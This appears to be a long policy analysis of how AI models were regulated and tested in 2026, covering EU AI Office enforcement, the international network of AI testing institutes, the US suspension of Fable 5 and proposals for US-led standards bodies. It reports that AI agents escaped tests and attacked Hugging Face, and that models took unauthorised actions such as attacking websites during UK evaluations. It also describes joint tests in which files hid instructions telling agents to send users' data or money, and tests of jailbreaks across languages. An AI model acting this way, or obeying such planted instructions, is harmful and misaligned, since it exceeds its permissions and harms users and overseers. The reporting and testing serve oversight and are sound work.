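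By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found a breach or fined anyone under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. On 2 December it also questioned Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

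Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office was still collecting information. It moved more slowly than the US government, which acted against Fable 5 in three days, but faster than the national regulators that the EU relies on to enforce data protection law.

### Ireland and the data protection system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. If a company processes personal data in several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main European base takes the lead. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have that base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles most of the largest cases. The system resembles the EU's early colleges for rating agencies.

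The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot settle their differences, the European Data Protection Board, on which all national regulators sit, decides. The board normally has a month to reach a two-thirds majority and can extend this by another month for complex cases. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead regulator must follow the board's decision on the disputed points.

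These deadlines apply to the dispute, but the original law set no general deadline for the investigation itself. Ireland opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and sent other regulators a draft decision two years later. Eight of them objected. The board ruled in July 2021, and in September Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, up from the €30 million to €50 million proposed in its draft. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about the legal basis for Meta's targeted advertising, but they did not lead to fines until January 2023. In a case over Meta's data transfers to the United States, Ireland did not want to impose a fine. The board overruled it, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

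The record only partly supports critics who say Ireland is lenient because its economy depends on American technology companies. Ireland has imposed most of the largest GDPR fines, and some of the delay comes from the difficulty of the cases and from companies' lawsuits. But in the WhatsApp and Meta cases, the other regulators had to push Ireland towards a tougher result. Their power to do this is a strength of the system, and bank colleges outside the EU have no equivalent. Using it also adds months to a case that may already have taken years.

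Under a new regulation the EU adopted in late 2025, the lead regulator should normally finish an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. A simplified procedure has a limit of 12 months. The deadlines apply only from April 2027, so they have not yet shortened any case. Even 15 months would be a long time in AI, because the leading model changes so often.

Regulators can act faster without a lead authority. In March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time, so no other country's regulator was its lead authority. It now serves European users through an Irish company, as Anthropic does. A GDPR-style system for AI models would probably have made Ireland's regulator the lead authority for both companies, and France's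 regulator the lead authority for Mistral, Europe's best-known developer.

The Irish experience only partly explains the decision to centralise, and mostly indirectly. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special duties for general-purpose models and left enforcement to national authorities. While legislators debated it, they also negotiated the Digital Services Act. They gave the Commission direct power to enforce that act's extra duties for very large online platforms, partly because they worried about another bottleneck in Ireland. When they later added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, they could copy that solution.

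Another reason, given in the AI Act itself, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few countries could hire enough specialists to test a frontier model, and 27 national teams would repeat the same work on the same few models. Pakosta's preference for central oversight suggests that small states see this problem too. Distrust of national regulators was probably not the main reason, since legislators left most uses of AI to them.

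### Staff and access to models

Pooling experts helps only if the AI Office has enough of them. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. In answer to a question from Parliament, the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Agence Europe reports that the Commission also pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The office has since gained the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

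Even with help from advisers and a cybersecurity agency, the AI Office needs permanent staff who can tell when a developer's report about its model is wrong, because the Act relies heavily on those reports. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results. Thirty-six people can question ten developers, but they would find it much harder to evaluate several models at once while also preparing cases against two companies with large legal teams.

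The AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen told Parliament that developers would have to provide access, where necessary, once the powers began in August. But the American government can block access. ZDFheute reports that ENISA waited months to test leading models, partly because of a temporary American export ban, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again. An Anthropic engineer faced with a lawful EU demand for access and an American export ban will probably obey the ban. The EU cannot resolve that conflict under the AI Act without the cooperation of the developer's home government.

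### Independence from a political Commission

The AI Office has no separate board or legal status. Its powers belong to the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute. ZDFheute quotes an unnamed EU official as saying that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

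One official's remark does not prove that the Commission has dropped a case, and the Commission's past conduct suggests that political pressure can delay a decision without stopping it. In September 2025 it held back an antitrust fine on Google, reportedly after its trade commissioner objected, then fined the company €2.95 billion within days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the AI rules despite American resistance. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would test that promise better than the information requests have.

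Political control has a democratic advantage, since the European Parliament can question commissioners about AI enforcement and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Parliament has less power over the ECB, which is better protected from political pressure. A separate AI agency with its own budget and staff would be harder for trade officials to influence, but under the *Meroni* judgment legislators could not easily give it as much discretion as the Commission has.

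### Reach over American and Chinese developers

The first legal dispute is over whether the Act covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore argue that it does not cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

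The EU's courts may reject this broad reading. The Commission has a narrower argument that looks stronger. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Because the exemption covers only work before a model's release, the argument would be easiest to make about a model already on sale in the EU when it escaped, and hardest to make about one the developer had never released.

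The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, who must normally appoint a representative there. The Commission's main leverage is its power to withdraw models from the EU market, which would cost OpenAI and Anthropic their revenue from European customers. A ban would also hurt European companies that depend on those models, and ZDFheute reports that the Commission is not currently considering one. A fine is easier to use, but even €400 million may have little effect on a company that spends many billions a year on computing.

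It is harder to enforce the rules against Chinese developers. Those that release open weights, such as Moonshot with its Kimi K3 model, may have few paying customers in Europe and little property there for the EU to seize. The Commission could order European websites and cloud companies to stop offering such a model, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

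## The network of AI safety institutes

The EU's AI Office also belongs to a group of ten government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their methods. Governments launched the group in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is the closest thing frontier AI has to a regulatory network, although most of its members are not regulators. Their agreements cover how to test a model but don't set out what a developer must do about the result.

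### Origins, members and output

At an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China had attended the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, but was "notable by its absence" from the founding members, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. The network listed the same ten members in July 2026.

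The members' technical experts first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, lists four areas of work in its fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*: safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries. TIME reported that Raimondo told the meeting it would not be smart to advance AI as quickly as possible without thinking about the consequences.

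Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake sexual images and impersonation. South Korea promised the most, $7.2 million over four years. The fact sheet gives no budget for the network itself, so joint work depends heavily on each member's own budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news report *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* (reporter.gr), and few other members are likely to have nearly as much.

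In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. The new name describes the joint work more accurately than the old one did, but it leaves out the aim of reducing risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) had said that the institutes would suggest ways to reduce risks as well as study them.

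UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, the network's first output of 2026. Members agreed, for example, that testers should decide in advance what they want to measure, state how uncertain their results are and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it. In the US, NIST also published the list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

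Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and several papers by individual institutes. Canada's institute argued that testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute recommended starting with light tests when money is short and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something.

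The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came 20 months after the San Francisco meeting. Advice on method goes out of date slowly, so the delay matters less than it would for a regulation. The narrow scope is a bigger problem. The document covers tests that software can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results. A regulator trying to understand why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would need guidance on several of these subjects. The network says it will give agents particular attention next.

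### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Their main purpose was to learn how to test models consistently across countries, rather than to score the models.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up instead of relying on a text it had been given. NIST reported that small differences in method and in how testers tuned the model could affect the results. A developer's own test scores therefore need careful reading, since even three well-equipped institutes had this difficulty with a model anyone could download.

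The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had about 700 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and staff at the institutes checked its judgments in the languages they knew. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups.

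*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model would give a warning but still provide part of the harmful instructions.

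A low score did not always mean a weak safeguard. If translators left English names in a Telugu prompt, for instance, the model received a mix of two languages, so the test measured something slightly different. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally. They also found that the AI judge was useful as a first check but needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms. The main results came from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human graders, so small gaps between languages do not mean much.

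Singapore and Britain each led half of the third exercise, on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States, which was also missing from the list for the second exercise. The cybersecurity half still used test code written by CAISI, the American body.

Singapore's half tested two models as agents on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one type of task, a user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless request. Across all tasks and languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise,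 where models only answered questions, the best category reached about 99%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, found that one agent seemed safer in Farsi than in English when it encountered hidden instructions. Its researchers concluded that the agent was probably just worse at using the Farsi tools needed to carry them out. They expect such agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A regulator that looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the danger was greater in English.

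Grading was inconsistent too. The two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The human figures also varied slightly, with the Canadian and French chapters giving English pass rates of 57% and 60% for the same agent.

For the cybersecurity half, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections, changing one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Making the output more random hurt one model and barely affected the other, although Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which was which. The choice of puzzle collection mattered most. Repeating each puzzle five times reduced the uncertainty about as much as repeating it ten times, which is useful for an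 institute with little money. The models ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate their capabilities.

In its 2026 guidance, which draws on this kind of experience, NAAIMES recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but not that they always use the same prompts. Identical prompts may be misleading when the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. Two institutes could therefore use different prompts and both be right, but they need to agree on the aim first and then record every change they make.

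The institutes did not report testing an unreleased frontier model in any of the three exercises. They mostly used open-weight models, which they could download without asking anyone. Each institute has to arrange early access to the most capable American models with each developer, and most institutes have no legal power to require it.

### The block on Britain's institute

UK AISI had more pre-release access to models than any other institute outside the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and others voluntarily let it test many new models. According to reporter.gr, UK AISI announced in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code.

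On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic's announcement said that only some US organisations had access, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

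Politico gave a fuller explanation in late September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior American official, the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

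The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But in the published remarks, the American official did not explain why a close ally's testing agency could not work on the model at the same time.

The White House had asked the companies to withhold the models but had not ordered them to. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, another Greek account of Politico's story, the companies had to either keep the models from UK AISI or risk angering the White House. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, since the June directive had taken two of its models offline.

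On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration would again let American developers give UK AISI early access to their models, according to Reuters's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The British government confirmed this the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech that it had worked with Washington to keep the institute's access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, but according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

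Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is known to have missed, and the gap lasted at least about six weeks. It is unclear from press reports whether the institute saw the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September, or whether it received Mythos 5.1 after the reversal. The White House may not have been the only cause. ITPro notes that British officials had earlier told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

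Even a short block shows how weak the network's position is. The United States was a founding member and the first chair, but membership gave Britain no right to see an American model. The request came from a White House security office, not from CAISI, the American member, so good relations between the two testing bodies could not prevent it. In the BCCI case, one supervisor had kept information from another, whereas here the home government went to the companies and cut off the information before it reached a foreign agency. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

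### The argument over testing without powers

The network's members defend their work by saying that governments need comparable test results before they can make sensible decisions about models. UK AISI argues that agreement between expert institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The joint exercises support this. If a law required agents to pass 80% of a set of fraud tests, but regulators had not agreed on how to grade them, the same agent might meet the standard in a country that used AI judges and miss it in one that used human graders.

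This approach is also possible now. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", but the United States has stayed in the network and published its agreed practices. The approach has support in China too. A researcher at a Beijing safety institute and another at Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which proposes that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only later explore recognising each other's results. The report suggests that Chinese institutes might join the technical work well before Beijing and Washington could agree on any rule, though it is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

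Regulators do not always need good measurements before they set rules. Bank regulators agreed on capital requirements in 1988, when their measures of risk were crude, and have been correcting them since. The EU has imposed testing duties on AI developers without waiting for the network. Its code of practice requires reproducible evaluations whose results hold outside the test, and the network's guidance cites this requirement. Better methods could help the AI Office tell whether a developer's tests are good enough, and experience of enforcing the rules would show which methods need the most work.

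The main objection to testing without powers is that the developer still makes every important decision. It chooses whether to provide the model, how long testers have and whether to release the model after a bad result. De Zoete described UK AISI's access as a product of "trusted relationships". An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason not to embarrass them. UK AISI's announcement in August suggests it has resisted this pressure at least once, but outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

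Nobody has to act on an AI institute's findings, whereas banks act on the FATF's lists. Among the network's members, only the EU AI Office could restrict a model in response to another institute's warning, and it would first have to make its own case under EU law.

Influence within the network is also uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classes Kenya's part in the second joint test as an "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. But Singapore built the tools and ran the tests, and the study found no record that Kenya had a right to choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. That label is a little harsh, since the institutes discussed the categories of harm together. In the third exercise Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks, some involving M-Pesa, a mobile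 payment service many Kenyans use. Singapore still ran those tests, and Kenya would need its own computing power and access to models to check the results independently.

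## Proposals for a forum led by the United States

A US government directive of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. Five days later, the heads of the leading American developers discussed an international forum with G7 leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international body, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed American regulators whose decisions would also affect people abroad.

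### The Fable 5 suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The ban on foreign nationals included those employed by Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

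Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed it. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Lutnick required a licence for any export, including access for a foreigner inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and one export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the step unprecedented. Other experts doubted that the requirement was lawful, because people use these models over the internet and the export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic complied at once,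 which left the question of legality open.

The evidence behind the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

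To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised American officials expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for their tests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

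Other countries had no say in the decisions to suspend Fable 5 and restore it, not even Britain, whose institute had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's customers in Brazil lost the models in one evening, though they had done nothing wrong. The FATF at least hears from a country before listing it.

The government's relations with Anthropic also made the order hard for outsiders to judge. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but foreign governments had no organization they could ask whether the danger was real.

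### The Évian pitch and Altman's forum

On 17 June, G7 leaders and the presidents of Egypt and South Korea had lunch with AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), the executives discussed a forum, possibly led by the United States, in which democratic countries would agree on standards for advanced models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that he hoped the standards would help ensure continued access to those models. He described the forum's purpose and likely members but did not specify its powers, budget or penalties.

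An official at OpenAI, which was promoting the forum, said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The comparison is still useful, because the board has influence without a treaty. But the Évian forum might include the companies it was meant to oversee, whereas banks have no seats on the board. The forum's American members would also have no federal law on AI safety to apply. A forum of democracies would leave out China, much as the board's predecessor left out emerging economies.

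Altman gave more detail on 1 July in a *Financial Times* article, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would sit on the forum. It would set standards and publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. Altman also wanted it to be a "governance mechanism over the labs" that would guard against unsafe racing. It would enforce its rules through access to the technology, which it would make available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Press accounts of the article do not mention who would fund the forum.

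Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds that the forum would certify countries and companies. This resembles jurisdictional certification, except that a country without a certificate could lose access to models as well as markets. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent. That agency's inspectors can visit nuclear plants, but SiliconANGLE points out that developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into, so the forum would have trouble checking whether anyone followed its rules.

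Altman also cannot promise that countries adopting the forum's standards would keep their access, though the offer depends on it. The June order cut off foreign users who had broken no rule, and the US government could do it again. It had already intervened a second time by early July, when OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Membership would be worth little unless the US government accepted limits on when it may cut members off.

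### Two American regulators

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Most of its money would probably come from industry, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive.

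The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit new frontier-class models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security. Over time it would write secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the method had proved reliable, developers would have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

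Although this would be an American body, Hassabis says its rules could apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compares the possible effect to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries rely on when they approve medicines. But he notes that a government that built a powerful model for its own military could ignore the tests, because it would not need American customers.

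Hassabis hopes the American scheme would be a starting point for shared international standards. Bank capital rules similarly grew out of a deal between Britain and the United States, but Japan sat on the Basel Committee that negotiated the final terms. Hassabis's proposal includes no place for foreign regulators.

Amodei's plan came on 10 June, two days before the government's letter. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In a detailed framework published alongside the essay, his company asks Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (Quartz, 2026). The EU uses the same figure to presume systemic risk. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover four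 dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a federal agency could block a model or withdraw one already in use. Amodei compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they fly. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, contrasts Anthropic's proposal with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

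Anthropic's protest against the June order was consistent with this plan. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would protect Anthropic from another order sent by letter on a Friday evening, but it would do less for foreign users, who would still depend on an agency that answers to American politicians.

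Aviation shows how that dependence can go wrong. Other countries had long relied on the FAA's certificates, but after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. Foreign regulators could ground it because they control their own airspace. They could also order a developer to stop selling an AI model in their countries, but they could not order it to stop testing the model in California, and the summer's incidents happened during tests.

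### Access as a sanction

Altman's forum would deny models to countries that break its rules, and Hassabis's body would deny the American market to developers that fail its tests. Neither sanction needs a treaty, because the United States already controls access to both the models and the market. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own servers, and both must obey American law. If the forum found that a country had broken the rules, an American official could have the companies cut off that country's access within hours.

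But cutting off a country only punishes the people who use models there. Most of the danger Altman describes comes from developers, and most of the leading ones are American. Denying GPT-6 to Kenya would not stop an agent from escaping from an OpenAI test. To discipline OpenAI, the forum would need either the US government to act against a company it also sees as a national asset, or enough other countries to jointly close their markets to OpenAI.

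The threat also weakens as other models improve. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the abilities that worried officials in June were already available in Kimi K2.7. In July its maker, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models and says came much earlier than many had expected. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of American models, though this was unproven when Kahn wrote. If they were right, access to American models helped produce a substitute for them.

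Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous attack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence, according to a headline in Kahn's newsletter. In a speech in Shanghai that month, China's president, Xi Jinping, supported open-source AI and offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries. A government that fears exclusion from Altman's forum can accept that offer, and it has more reason to do so after each sudden suspension.

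The sanction still had some force in mid-2026, because American models kept a lead and a large open model needs a lot of computing power to run. It probably matters most to governments that want the best tools for defending their networks, but many of those are close American allies, the countries least likely to need punishing. Closing the American market, like closing the EU's, would also be a weak threat against a developer that gives its weights away.

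### Enforceability, capture and independence

In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the think tank Brookings urged governments to accept the Évian proposal with two changes. It wanted governments and civil society to help write the standards, and it wanted the standards to be enforceable, since "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion". Brookings, which discloses that Google and Meta are donors, also wanted the standards to cover how developers treat competitors and the businesses that build on their models. It argued that companies would prefer to limit the work to technical questions, which would let governments appear to have acted.

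Brookings cites the FATF and the Basel Committee as bodies whose standards were not voluntary in practice. Countries that need foreign banks do have to follow the FATF's standards, but the United States had still not adopted the 2017 Basel package. An AI standard could also stall in Congress. Adding competition rules to the standard would make it fairer to smaller companies but give large developers more to oppose.

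Smaller companies have another reason to worry, according to Axios. The rules might protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from rivals, because those three have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification. Hassabis would address this by exempting every model below the frontier threshold. That would spare most start-ups and universities, but not a small open-source team that built a frontier model.

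FINRA's record gives critics some support. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, while one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. The consultancy is not neutral, because it advises law firms that work on securities cases. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to the plan's voluntary start and asked for independent audits and a precise timetable for making the plan mandatory.

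The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is a little too harsh on Hassabis's plan. An issuer could switch to a more generous agency, but AI developers would face a single standards body and pay a compulsory fee, so they would have no way to reward it for a good result. They could still influence it through its board. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members, but the council's experts warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

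They would therefore use industry funds for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. They also raise two problems that FINRA never had. First, a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings might have to be secret. Second, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. Secrecy would make them more reluctant, because they would have to trust results they could not see.

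Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks government control is the greater danger. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026. He reads the decision to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the president, who can dismiss its head at will. This would apply to Amodei's agency and to the officials who supervised a body like Hassabis's.

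Gadinis prefers the example of international accounting standards. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973, which ran as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements, and outside auditors would check that each developer had met them.

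This is the most international of the ideas for a standards body, and it would give no single president control. But Gadinis's own history shows that the accounting board became independent because a government agency pressured it, and that companies then followed its standards because national laws required them to. Auditors also need supervision. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public body to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Governments would have to do the same work for an AI board, and someone would still have to stop a developer that failed its audit.

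### Self-policing since September 2026

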